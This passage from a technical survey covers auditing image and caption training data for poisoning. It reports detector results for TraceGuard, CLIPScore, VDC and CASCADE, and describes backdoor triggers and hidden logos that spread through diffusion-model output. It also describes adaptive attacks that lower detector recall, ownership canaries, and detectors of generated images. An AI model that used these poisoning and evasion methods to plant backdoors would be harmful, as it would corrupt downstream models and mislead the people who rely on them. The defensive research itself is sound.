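| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 6.3% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| CBV | 7.6% | 8.0% | 12.8% | 90.0% |
| Average recall, all 19 | 36.5% | 46.9% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Average false positive rate, all 19 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

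CLIPScore caught more than 93% of the poison from six attacks and less than 27% from each of the other 13, so its average is a poor guide to how it performs on individual attacks. VDC wrongly flagged about 31% of the clean pairs in most tests on CC3M, compared with at most 4.1% on average in its own paper. This is probably because VDC's own tests used carefully labelled photographs, whereas CC3M has loosely written web captions that fail a strict check even when nobody has tampered with them.

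One baseline result conflicts with the earlier test of the features. CLIP similarity caught 2% of the BadCLIP poison in that test, at a false positive rate of 5%, but CLIPScore filtering caught 97.7% of it in the main comparison, at a false positive rate of 3.6%. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference, which makes it harder to judge how much TraceGuard improves on the simpler method.

After training on the filtered data, the attack metric, usually the attack success rate, was at most 1% in 13 configurations and at most 10% in 17. Two of the attacks barely worked even without filtering, at 0.02% and 4.4%. For BadCLIP++, removing the same number of examples at random left an attack success rate of 88.8%, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard, so the benefit came from which examples TraceGuard removed.

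### Why the density detector caught so little

In their own paper, Huang and colleagues reported far better results for the density detector. With SLOF scores and a ResNet-50 image encoder, a randomly chosen poisoned image outscored a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time for every attack. For a patch trigger in CC3M, a threshold that caught 95% of the poisoned images wrongly flagged 0.25% of the clean ones.

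In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the same detector caught 4.8% of the examples poisoned with a patch trigger and flagged 4.95% of the clean ones, which is no better than deleting examples at random. The large gap between the two teams' results suggests that they gave the detector different features. Huang and colleagues took theirs from a CLIP model that had learned the trigger from the suspect data, whereas a ready-made CLIP model wouldn't have learned it.

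That explanation is an inference, because Li and colleagues name the encoder they used for TraceGuard but not the one for the density detector. They say only that they used official code and recommended settings when available. If they did train a model on the suspect data, the amount of data may have mattered, since their CC3M tests used 100,000 pairs and the original tests used 2.3 million. The encoder's design also matters. The lowest figure in the original paper was 71% with a different encoder, ViT-B/16, instead of 97%.

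The average also includes cases that are poor tests of how well density separates poisoned from clean data. The detector flagged nothing in three configurations, and nine involved fine-tuning vision-language models, although Huang and colleagues designed it for CLIP training data. The 7.4% is therefore poor evidence of how well the detector works when used as intended, after a trial training run.

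### Where TraceGuard fails

In the main test, TraceGuard caught every example poisoned by BadCLIP++, at a poison rate that the figures imply was about 0.3%. But when Li and colleagues drew new samples of clean and poisoned data to vary the rate, TraceGuard removed none of this attack's poison at any of the four tested rates below 5%, though it deleted 10% of the collection each time. The perfect score evidently depended on the particular sample. Against another attack, recall fell from 100% to 3.4% when the poison rate rose from 10% to 20%.

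The choice of encoder matters just as much. When the team repeated all 19 tests with four other pairs of image and text encoders and the same settings, average recall fell from 98.4% to between 63% and 72% with three pairs, and to 28% with the fourth, SigLIP. One CLIP model gave 100% recall on BadCLIP++ and 0% on a different attack, while another gave 1% and 99.6%. An auditor who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't tell which encoder to choose. The 98.4% may also partly reflect settings that happen to suit the default encoder.

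One attack can also keep TraceGuard from detecting another in the same collection. When BadCLIP++ was mixed with three other attacks, TraceGuard caught at least 90% of the poison from each of the others but less than 1% from BadCLIP++. When BadCLIP++ was mixed with Patch Backdoor alone, TraceGuard caught all the BadCLIP++ poison but missed 95% of the Patch Backdoor poison. TraceGuard selects only one final set, which may not cover every pattern.

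TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples from single-source collections that contained no poison. This is partly by design, because it removes the top 1% even when no fraction has enough contrast. In a mixture of four equally large sources, it removed 20% of the examples overall. It removed 6% of those from one part of COCO, a set of captioned photographs, but 41% of those from CC3M, which had lost only 5% on its own. If an auditor combines photographs with generated images, TraceGuard might similarly remove much of one source just because it differs from the other, but nobody has tested this.

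Filtering can reduce ordinary performance even without false alarms. On Shadowcast, filtering reduced the model's accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 72%. Removing only the poisoned examples reduced it to 70%, so the model had also been learning something useful from them.

Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how TraceGuard works. Hiding the poison often weakened the attack. One adapted version of BadCLIP++ reduced TraceGuard's recall to 1%, but its success rate without any filter fell from 87% to 8%. Hiding the poison did not weaken Text-Guided Backdoor in this way. This attack on image search combines a trigger word with faint image changes. An adapted version reduced recall from 100% to 12.7% and succeeded 16.5% of the time after filtering, compared with 1.6% for the original. The success rates varied a lot between training runs, but the fall in recall is clear. The theory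 requires the poison to have a combined effect on the trained model, but it does not require the poison to look unusual to a particular encoder.

### Poison left behind

TraceGuard caught 91.3% of the poisoned examples from ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1% before filtering to 94.0% after. To find out why, Li and colleagues trained more models on the same data with different examples removed.

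| Examples removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Only the poison that TraceGuard caught | 79.0% |
| All the poison | 1.6% |
| Everything that TraceGuard flagged | 91.7% |
| The same number of examples, all clean and chosen at random | 94.4% |

TraceGuard missed enough poisoned examples for the attack to keep working. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 900 poisoned examples, of which 78 would have remained after filtering. That may not be a small number, since Yao and colleagues discuss attacks that need only 30 poisoned captions per class. Deleting clean examples may also have helped the attacker by making the remaining poison a larger share of the data, though each row of results comes from a single training run.

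An attack's success also depends on which examples remain after filtering. CLIPScore and VDC each caught about 94% of the ToxicTextCLIP poison, but filtering with CLIPScore reduced the attack's success by 46 percentage points, while filtering with VDC made no difference. Against PoisonedEncoder, one of the image-only attacks, CLIPScore removed just 18% of the poison, but the success rate fell from 100% to zero. Recall is therefore an unreliable guide to safety. To find out whether the remaining poison still works, an auditor has to train a model and test it, and the test requires some idea of what the attacker wanted.

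### Captions that share a template

Generated captions often repeat the same wording. A captioning model may begin thousands of descriptions with "The image shows", and a developer may fill one prompt template with different nouns. Li and colleagues didn't test the effect of such wording separately, so that effect has to be inferred from how the features work.

Text-span frequency would probably become less useful because it records only the most common phrase in each caption. If every caption begins with "The image shows", every example gets the same value and the tractor phrase no longer affects it. Shared wording could also lead the text encoder to give unrelated captions similar embeddings. A clean picture's text neighbours might then show unrelated subjects, as the poisoned dog's do.

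The refinement step offers some protection because it ignores phrases that are common throughout the collection. A template that a developer used for only a small batch is more of a problem. If 800 images in a collection of a million share an unusual prompt, the prompt is rare overall but may be frequent among the suspicious examples, as an attacker's phrase would be. TraceGuard might then delete the whole batch.

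Generated captions could also make poisoned pairs easier to find. If they describe the pictures more accurately than web captions do, fewer clean pairs will look mismatched. This should also help VDC and CLIPScore, provided that no attacker has caused the captioning model to produce false captions.

The closest evidence on templates comes from the two image-only attacks, for which the team paired each image with a short prompt containing its class name. TraceGuard caught all the poisoned data from both attacks, with false positive rates of 0% and 10%. But with two of the other encoders, it caught none of the poisoned data from PoisonedEncoder. The prompts were also much simpler than the long descriptions that captioning models now write.

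A rival filter, CASCADE, depends even more on how captions are worded. Chen and colleagues first use a captioning model to estimate what text would fit each image, and collect the pairs whose actual captions fit worst. They then look for other captions that resemble these. This works because the attacks they studied build false captions from template sentences, so poisoned captions have similar features. If ordinary captions also come from templates, many of them could resemble the suspicious group.

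On CC3M with a poison rate of 0.5%, CASCADE had an average false positive rate of 5.79% at the threshold that caught all the poison. An auditor couldn't set that threshold exactly without knowing which examples were poisoned. CASCADE includes a statistical limit on the share of poison it misses, but the limit holds only if the hidden poison resembles the examples already found.

As with LightShed, an auditor of synthetic data could first test either filter on trusted output from the same generator, here made with the same prompt templates.

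### Data without text

All six of TraceGuard's features use text, so it can't check a folder of unlabelled images. Neither can CLIPScore, VDC or CASCADE. Adding class names, as Li and colleagues did, requires knowing the classes, and those names may contain the information that exposes the poison.

An auditor could generate captions for the images, but this is a weak substitute. As with Nightshade, a correct new caption leaves no mismatch to find, and a perturbation that misleads the captioning model may also mislead the filter's encoder. Without text, the filter can only compare the images with one another, and an encoder that is insensitive to a faint trigger will place a triggered image among ordinary pictures of the same subject.

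## Hidden marks passed from a generator's training data to its images

A supplier of synthetic data can pass on poisoned data without altering any images itself. If someone poisoned the training images of the supplier's generator, the generator may reproduce the trigger in new images, and a classifier trained on those may acquire the backdoor. In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) traced triggers from photographs to a diffusion model, and from the model's output to a classifier.

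### How often triggers reappear

The team trained a small diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on ImageNette, which has ten ImageNet classes, and on Caltech15, which has 15 classes of 200 photographs each. In ImageNette, they added a trigger to pictures of other things and captioned them "A photo of a garbage truck", but added no triggers to real pictures of garbage trucks. One trigger was a small black and white square, and another was a faint Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image.

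At a poison rate of 10%, the fine-tuned model put the square in 73.4% of the 1,000 pictures generated from requests for garbage trucks. In 54.0% of the 1,000, the square appeared with something other than a garbage truck, as in the poisoned photographs. In another 19.4%, it appeared with a real-looking garbage truck, a combination that never occurred in the training data.

Pan and colleagues call this trigger amplification. Comparing 73.4% with the 10% poison rate exaggerates it, because all the poison has the same caption. If p is the poison rate among the other classes, N the number of pictures in those classes and T the number of genuine target pictures, the share of training pictures with the target caption that carry the trigger is

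pN / (pN + T).

With ten equally sized classes and p at 10%, this share is 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. The table compares it with the share of generated pictures that carried the trigger.

| Collection | Poison rate | Trigger in training pictures with the target caption | Trigger in generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | about 31% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette | 10% | about 47% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90.4% |
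| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94.0% |

The increase is still large. One contributor is guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. Raising it produced more triggers, probably because guidance strengthens the features that distinguish pictures with that caption, including the trigger.

At a poison rate of 1%, most of the generated images that contained the trigger matched their prompts. The generator had in effect turned dirty-label poison into clean-label poison. Checking images against their captions might have caught the original poisoned photographs, but it would miss most of the generated images with triggers.

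General quality checks wouldn't help either. Pan and colleagues measured the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. On prompts about other ImageNette classes, a normally trained model scored 22.91, and the two poisoned models scored 22.88 and 22.94.

### Detecting the trigger in generated images

Pan and colleagues ran three existing detectors on the poisoned photographs and on the same number of generated images. They measured the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned image above a random clean one. This chance was higher for the generated images in all 54 comparisons, by about 6 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 0.1 points to 25.2 points (from 55.1% to 80.3%).

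The team attributes the gain to the greater number of triggers. But this measure doesn't depend on how many images are poisoned, so the generated triggers may also be more uniform or more prominent than the originals.

The finding has limited use for cleaning data. The detectors rely on a classifier trained on the poisoned photographs, so this isn't a pre-training audit. An auditor would also have to train a generator, which took about 24 hours on four GPUs for these small collections. The flagged images are the generator's output, so they may show that the training set contains poison without identifying the poisoned photographs.

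### What classifiers learn from the output

The team then trained classifiers on the generated images alone. The table gives the attack success rate for selected tests, including some that used WaNet's slight warping as the trigger.

| Collection and trigger | Poison rate | Trained on poisoned photographs | Trained on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 1% | 87.1% | 0.7% |
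| ImageNette, square | 5% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, warping | 5% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
| Caltech15, square | 5% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, faint picture | 1% | 83.0% | 47.7% |
| Caltech15, warping | 5% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

Pan and colleagues suggest using a poisoned generator to clean data, because the attack success rate fell below 2% at a poison rate of 1%. This held for all three triggers on ImageNette, but on Caltech15 two of the three still succeeded 29.6% and 47.7% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from about 99% to 91–97% on ImageNette and from nearly 100% to 87–91% on Caltech15.

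The rates are low because most pictures with the trigger really do show a garbage truck, so the classifier can recognise the truck without relying much on the trigger. This protection may disappear if the attacker chooses a trigger designed to work with correct labels.

In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10 after adding a backdoor trigger to every picture in one class, without changing any labels. Classifiers trained with the model's output acquired the backdoor, with attack success rates from about 60% to nearly 100% across five attacks.

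Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion in the ordinary way gave a very different result, with a success rate of 2.5% for COMBAT, the clean-label attack that also did poorly on generated images in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. Lu and colleagues say this is because the model's earlier training makes new fine patterns harder to learn, its compressed version of an image loses fine detail, and its denoising steps treat what remains as noise. Xiang and colleagues point to the classifier instead. On one dataset, a clean classifier gave the correct class an average confidence of 0.45 for generated images with the trigger, compared with 0.33 for photographs with it. A new model is less likely to rely on the trigger if the images are still easy to classify without it. On their other dataset the difference was only 0.01, so this can't be the whole explanation.

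Hidden marks passed into the generated images much better when Lu and colleagues changed how they fine-tuned the generator. A supplier who unknowingly fine-tunes a large model on poisoned pictures may therefore pass on little of a faint, fine-grained trigger, but a deliberately altered generator is more dangerous. Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model*, altered Stable Diffusion to add a trigger when the prompt contains certain words. They trained twelve kinds of classifier on its output plus a small share of real photographs. In one test with 10,000 generated images, the attack succeeded 50.3% of the time when 0.5% of prompts contained the words, and 94.2% of the time when 2% did.

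The triggered images in that attack had false labels, but BLIP, a vision-language model, accepted the labels of 97.2% of the 180 images it checked. The trigger caused errors in BLIP as well as in the classifiers. *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026) also reports high attack success in classifiers trained on a backdoored generator's output, using CIFAR-10 and two traffic-sign datasets.

### Logos that reappear without a special prompt

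A mark can also spread through a generator without causing any misclassification. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) blended small logos into the scenes of training pictures, for example on a backpack, with captions that didn't mention them. They fine-tuned SDXL on 3,000 synthetic pictures from Midjourney and, separately, on 78 tarot cards.

When every Midjourney picture in the training data contained the logo, it appeared in 45.0% of the new images, although no prompt asked for a logo. The rate was 25.6% when half the training pictures contained the logo and 10.5% when a quarter did. The tarot results were similar.

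Here the mark became rarer in the output than in the training data. Pan and colleagues found the opposite, probably because their trigger always came with the same caption, while these logos came with every kind of caption. When Jang and colleagues put the logo only in pictures of backpacks, or only in pictures whose captions contained a common phrase about quality, it appeared in 48.5% and 45.5% of the generated images, respectively, at a poison rate of just 5%.

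They tried several filters on the altered pictures:

- CLIP's image-caption similarity score changed by 0.01 or less on average, so a CLIP filter would have removed few of them.
- People who reviewed 25 altered and 25 original pictures, knowing that some might be manipulated, rejected few of the altered ones. They easily spotted logos that the team had simply pasted in.
- GPT-4o, judging one picture at a time, rejected altered pictures at close to the rate at which it wrongly rejected originals.
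- GPT-4o did better when it saw several pictures together. Once it had noticed the logo in one, it consistently found it in later ones.

It makes sense that the last filter worked, since a small emblem that is unremarkable on one backpack stands out when it appears on forty unrelated objects. But Jang and colleagues demonstrated the filter with examples rather than error rates, and showing a model many pictures at once takes a lot of computation. When they joined four pictures into one, GPT-4o often found the logo but still missed some altered pictures.

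The team also fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered output from the first, and it produced logos too. If the first model adds the logo to half its images, the second model's training set has a 50% poison rate. If the average rates above held at each step, the logo would appear in about a quarter of the second model's images and about a tenth of a third model's. The logo would fade with each model, but slowly enough to affect several of them.

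A generator can hide logos in its images that become visible only when someone edits them. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026), in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, altered a generator so that its images contained nearly invisible logos. When an ordinary editing model later edited these images, the logo became visible in 32.2% of cases on average. This happened most often when the edit suited the brand. In a preliminary test with a car-maker's hidden logo, asking the editor to add a car revealed the logo 45% of the time, while asking it to add a bag revealed the logo 4% of the time. Regenerating the background of the images before editing stopped 92.3% of these attacks. If the supplier or the trainer edits images after generating them, an auditor should therefore check the edited versions as well.

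### A backdoor with correct captions

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, describes a backdoor in the generator. The attacker slightly perturbs some training images and rewords their captions without making them false. After training, a prompt that combines a particular word with a particular sentence structure produces an image the attacker chose, in one case a skeleton in response to a prompt about a person.

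The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 3,300 ordinary pairs, 50 poisoned ones and 300 others that made the trigger more specific. People judged the attack successful 97.2% of the time on average across three targets. None of the filters in *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* offered a practical defence:

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Detectors of unsafe images | Flagged none of the poisoned images, but all of those from two dirty-label attacks |
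| Perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text is | 145 for poisoned captions and 153 for clean ones |
| Three human reviewers | Judged all 50 poisoned pairs consistent, in a mix with 150 clean ones |
| Adding noise to the images | Nearly eliminated the backdoor, but badly degraded the pictures |

The result for the unsafe-image detectors is little evidence of how well they would find hidden perturbations, since these tools detect nudity or weapons and the poisoned images show neither. The human result is more informative, although it comes from only three people and one older model. The perturbation works much like Nightshade's, so a detector like LightShed might learn to find it from samples of the attack.

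Unlike a logo that appears at random, this backdoor affects a batch of generated images only if some of the prompts contain the trigger. A batch generated without the trigger may therefore be clean even though the generator has a backdoor.

### Marks that data owners add

SpectralCanary, the mark that lets owners test whether a generator trained on their pictures, blends a secret image (the canary) into each one. The blending works on Fourier wave patterns. If X is the strength of a pattern in the owner's picture and V its strength in the canary, the marked picture has

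X̂ = X + αM(V − X).

The blending strength α is 0.02. M is 1 for the broadest patterns and falls toward 0 for fine detail. The broadest patterns therefore move 2% of the way toward the canary, while fine detail hardly changes.

The owner trains a network, the verifier, to tell the original pictures from the marked ones. To test a suspect generator, the owner collects 30 of its images and scores each with the verifier. One version of the test compares these scores with 300 scores for images from generators that never saw the mark. It measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance. Another version checks whether the mean of the 30 scores exceeds a threshold the owner set in advance.

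Ho and colleagues set the false positive rate for single images at 1%. Across eight combinations of model and training conditions, the verifier recognised an average of 91.1% of images from generators trained on marked pictures of Pokémon characters. At those rates, it would flag about 27 of 30 images from a marked generator and usually none of 30 from an unmarked one. Across five kinds of pictures, including medical scans and sketches, the average was 92.4%, with a low of 78.9% for satellite images.

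Accuracy for whole generators averaged 94.8%, but in one case it was much lower. When the trainer randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the pictures for Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy fell to 58.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The verifier still recognised 65.9% of single images in that case, which should be enough to judge a generator from 30 images. However, the threshold for single images could be chosen to suit the altered conditions, while the threshold for whole generators was set beforehand, so much of the failure seems to come from calibration.

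False accusations are harder to assess because each combination included only five unmarked generators, too few to measure a low false positive rate. The first version of the test can give p-values below one in a trillion, but these account only for chance in which images the owner sampled, not for differences between generators. Ho and colleagues compared each suspect with a generator trained on the same pictures without the mark, whereas an owner in a real dispute would have to rely on other generators. They recommend treating a positive result as statistical evidence that needs independent support.

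The mark lasts because it is a broad pattern. Broad marks did better than equally strong marks in fine detail, by 16.9 percentage points on the Pokémon pictures and 88.9 points on medical images. This fits Lu and colleagues' explanation of why fine triggers disappear in Stable Diffusion. The mark also survived when another diffusion model first recreated every training picture, and the test for whole generators was still 100% accurate. A supplier who makes "synthetic" variants of scraped pictures in this way may therefore pass on the owners' marks.

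### Finding a mark without knowing its purpose

An auditor who receives marked images can't run the owner's test, because the owner must keep the canary and the verifier secret. Anyone who knows the canary and the settings can largely reverse the blending. The auditor might still notice the mark by averaging thousands of images, which cancels most of their individual content and leaves what they share.

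The result would be a faint, blurred pattern that could be an owner's canary, a hostile trigger or a style artefact, since all three can look alike in the data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people can add such marks without telling later users of the data.

A canary can also show that the generator learned from pictures used without permission, which may give the recipient a legal problem rather than a security one. If the marked pictures supply most of one class, a classifier might also learn to associate the canary with that class, much as CLIP associated the repeated cake pictures with one caption. It is not known whether a mark as weak as 2% could have that effect, but an auditor can test for it by adding the averaged pattern to other pictures and checking whether a trained model's outputs change.

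### Checks before accepting a batch

The most direct check is to sample the generator, or to group the delivered images by prompt if the supplier won't give access to it. If a mark appears in a share q of the images for a prompt, the chance that n images all lack it is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If 10% of images carry a mark, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one marked image. If 1% carry it, a 95% chance takes about 300 images. The auditor has to sample each class separately, because the triggers in the study by Pan and colleagues were tied to one caption. A collection with 1,000 classes would therefore need 30,000 images even at the 10% rate. The auditor should then compare the images as a set, since reviewers who saw the pictures one at a time mostly missed the logos.

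The choice of test prompts matters as much as the number of images. Tidy prompts would miss the trigger words used by Al Nahian and colleagues, some of which were common misspellings of class names. An auditor should ask for the exact prompts behind the delivered images, including any typing errors, and separately check images whose prompts contain unusual wording.

An auditor can also compare the output with images that a trusted copy of the generator made from the same prompts. Overall averages are unreliable for this comparison. Al Nahian and colleagues found that, for 100 ordinary prompts about dogs, images from the altered generator were almost as similar to the original generator's images (0.689) as the original's images were to one another (0.690). A network trained to tell the two sets apart would be more sensitive, but it can distinguish almost any two generators, so it would also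 pick up harmless differences. The best reference is a copy fine-tuned in the same way on trusted pictures. Comparing two batches from that copy shows how much variation to expect by chance.

Tracing the generator's training data is the only one of these checks that can explain a mark, and it is most practical for fine-tuning data. Nobody can review the billions of pictures behind a large public model, but a supplier who fine-tuned one on 78 tarot cards or 3,000 Midjourney pictures can hand those over, and the auditor can run the detectors for training data on them. The supplier should also identify the exact model file and its source so the auditor can compare it with the publisher's original. If the file is available, the auditor can check its weights and denoising steps for a backdoor. *STEDiff* (2026) reports detecting up to 99.8% of backdoors in text-to-image models this way.

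## Style artefacts in generated images

Averaging a batch of images can expose style artefacts as well as marks that someone added. Every image from a generator passes through the same network, so anything the network does the same way each time leaves a pattern that the images share.

### Where the regularities come from

Many image generators compute a small grid of numbers, which a decoder then enlarges, or upsamples, into pixels. If the decoder enlarges the grid by a factor of four in each direction, each position becomes a block of 4 by 4 pixels. The decoder treats every block in much the same way, so if it makes one corner slightly too bright, the error repeats every four pixels across the picture. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) reports such patterns in two latent diffusion models, the same type of model as Stable Diffusion. Both enlarge by a factor of four, and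 their output had peaks of energy at multiples of 1/4 of a cycle per pixel.

Preference tuning narrows the range of composition and colour in generated images. In this step, often the last in training a generator, developers score its pictures with a reward model, a network trained to predict which pictures people like, and adjust the generator to raise the scores. If the reward model slightly overrates some look, tuning pushes every picture toward it. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuned generators produced similar faces, styles, layouts and tones for varied prompts, and often overexposed the picture. One widely used reward model gave a high score to an oily, over-rendered picture whose prompt asked for minimalism, while a person gave it a low score. Adding "realistic"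 to the prompt of a glossy picture lowered the reward, which suggests that the reward model had not been penalising the gloss, or had even been rewarding it.

Prompts can add regularities too. Someone who requests 10,000 pictures with "soft studio lighting" gets much the same light in all of them. In *DailyBench*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the prompts for a set of test images more varied by having a model describe many photographs and using each description as a prompt. This doesn't remove all repetition, because captions from one model often have a similar structure and length, as the *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (Meituan, 2025) notes.

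### How averaging exposes a fingerprint

In a single picture, a decoder's pattern is far weaker than the content. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) adapted a method for identifying cameras to recover the pattern from many pictures. With a Fourier transform added at the end, it has four steps:

1. Run a denoising filter f on each image Xᵢ. The result keeps the scene and loses the fine irregularities.
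2. Subtract the result from the original to get the noise residual, Rᵢ = Xᵢ − f(Xᵢ).
3. Average the residuals of N images: F̂ = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ.
4. Apply a Fourier transform to the average and look for isolated peaks.

The method assumes that each residual is the sum of a fingerprint F shared by every picture and a random part Wᵢ that varies between pictures. Averaging N residuals preserves F and shrinks the random part by a factor of √N.

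Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255, the fingerprint is a wave with a strength of 0.1, and the random part typically varies by 5. Averaging 1,000 pictures reduces the random part to 5/√1,000, or about 0.16, which is larger than the fingerprint at any one pixel. But the Fourier transform gathers the wave from the whole picture into one peak. For a single picture of 256 by 256 pixels, the peak is about 2.6 times the typical random value at other frequencies. With more than 30,000 frequencies, chance alone usually produces a value more than 3 times the typical one, so the fingerprint doesn't stand out. After averaging 1,000 pictures, its peak is about 81 times the typical random value. Real residuals don't match these figures exactly, because their random parts aren't fully independent.

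The 2018 experiments used images from GANs (generative adversarial networks), including one that turned pictures of oranges into apples and one that generated images of kitchens. Each generator's residuals correlated with its own fingerprint and not with the other's. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) averaged 1,000 residuals per generator and found strong peaks for all the GANs tested and for three diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion.

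An auditor can use this method before training, without captions or samples of an attack. But it needs many images of the same size from the same generator. Random cropping would shift the pattern between images and blur the average. Like a plain average of the images, the result doesn't show whether a pattern is deliberate.

### Why developers remove generated images

Large collections of web images now include many generated ones, which developers of image generators often try to remove. Google removed them from Imagen 3's training data to keep the model from learning their artefacts or biases, according to *Imagen 3* (2024). The data still included synthetic text, because Google's Gemini models wrote some of the captions.

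Alibaba's developers similarly excluded images generated by other AI models from Qwen-Image's training data, because these can contain visual artefacts, distorted text, biases and false content. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) puts the synthetic share of the data at about 5%, made up of images in which a program drew text onto backgrounds, slides and other templates. None of the filters it lists is designed to detect generated images, so some may have entered with the web data.

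Tencent used a detector to filter generated images out of its training data, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). The developers argue that such images distort the natural distribution of the data and make it harder for training to converge. They also discarded every image from sources with a high proportion of generated content. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, explains that checking images individually leaves too many generated ones behind when a source is heavily contaminated. Tencent began with more than 10 billion images and kept less than 45% after applying all its filters, which also removed duplicates, watermarked pictures and technically defective images.

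In experiments by Meituan's developers, a small fraction of generated images in the training data gave LongCat-Image's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The model also settled early on a narrow range of results, which limited how realistic later fine-tuning could make its images. The developers built a detector to remove generated images, then reused it as a reward model, so that LongCat-Image scored better when its pictures looked less artificial.

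Meituan's developers say they removed all generated images from the first two stages of training, but they also describe adding some of their own to the second stage, at a low ratio, to cover rare subjects and styles. They also used hand-picked generated images in fine-tuning. They therefore seem to object to unselected images from unknown generators, not to all synthetic data.

In 2026, developers still differed in how they handled generated images in training data. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) removed generated images only when its classifier identified them with high confidence. *Lens* (2026) deliberately included public synthetic data in its training set of about 800 million images.

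A filter that discards useful images can also harm the model. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which an extra heuristic filter on the training images cut the model's score for drawing text from 0.5243 to 0.1180, and the developers dropped the filter. The test did not isolate the effect of a generated-image detector.

### How well detectors find generated images

Jiang and colleagues tested published detectors on pictures from seven recent generators and on real images from the web. Several detectors had scored 91–96% on GenImage, an older test set whose newest generator dates from 2022. On the new pictures, such detectors scored 52–79%, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows four detectors' results on three of the generators, and each detector's false positive rate averaged over all seven tests.

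| Detector | Real images wrongly flagged | Stable Diffusion 3.5 images caught | FLUX.2 images caught | Nano Banana 2 images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniFD | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| DDA | 14.0% | 76.3% | 22.7% | 45.3% |
| PROBE | 12.0% | 96.7% | 28.7% | 42.5% |
| DINO-Det | 5.9% | 73.9% | 51.5% | 29.4% |

DDA is one of the published detectors that Tencent's developers cite in describing their filter, although they may have used a different version. It detected 49.4% of the generated images, averaged over the seven generators. If it performed the same way on a million web images, 5% of them generated, it would remove about 24,700 of the 50,000 generated images and about 133,000 (14%) of the 950,000 real ones. The generated share would fall only from 5% to 3%.

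A detector this weak can still help to judge whole sources. It would flag about 14% of the images from a source with no generated content and about 35% from a source where 60% were generated. That difference is easy to see with thousands of images per source. The comparison fails if the false alarm rate differs between sources, for example because one website compresses its photographs more heavily.

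Retraining on newer images helps, but the gain is narrower than it first appears. Jiang and colleagues retrained the detectors on output from Qwen-Image and tested them again. They also tested them on images compressed as JPEGs at quality 50, and on four older collections of real and generated images from the web. The table gives average accuracy.

| Detector | Seven generators, original detector | After retraining | After retraining, compressed images | After retraining, web collections |
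|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 56.0% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 59.7% |
| DDA | 67.7% | 84.0% | 57.1% | 50.4% |
| DINO-Det | 76.5% | 92.6% | 82.5% | 71.6% |

One of the seven generators is a later version of Qwen-Image, so not all of the generators in the test were entirely unseen. The web collections also differ from the training data in their photographs and in how websites processed the files. A detector that does well on one new test set may therefore perform close to chance on the next.

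The best results come from very large detectors trained on many generators and kinds of damage. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with images from 42 generators. The organisers supplied training images from 20 of these generators and kept most of the stronger ones for testing. They measured the chance that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. The winning entry reached 99.7% on undamaged images and 97.2% after the organisers had applied up to five changes to each image, such as blurring, noise or compression. Another entry reached 99.5% on undamaged images but 83.4% on damaged ones.

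The winners had added pictures from recent commercial generators to their training data, so some of the test generators may not have been new to their detector. Speed is another obstacle, as the second-place entry processed 2.21 images per second on one Nvidia A100 GPU. At that rate, checking Tencent's 10 billion images would take one GPU about 143 years, or 1,000 GPUs about 52 days.

Results were much worse on images that had circulated with claims about real events. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 generated or edited images, mostly from news and fact-checking pages, and 638 genuine photographs. On average, ten specialised visual detectors caught 27.6% of the generated or edited images and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the genuine photographs. Eight general-purpose models that can read images did better, at 51.9% and 5.6%, partly by using knowledge of the events.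 When Yu and colleagues cropped surrounding text and watermarks out of 126 of the images, the general-purpose models' detection rate on those images fell by 12.8 percentage points. This test is harder than most data filtering because it includes photographs with only a small edited area.

### When a detector recognises the file format

Some detectors may do well in tests by recognising how a file was saved. Photographs are usually JPEG files, which discard fine detail, while generated images are often PNG files, which don't. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) therefore uses a dataset in which every image was saved as a JPEG with identical settings.

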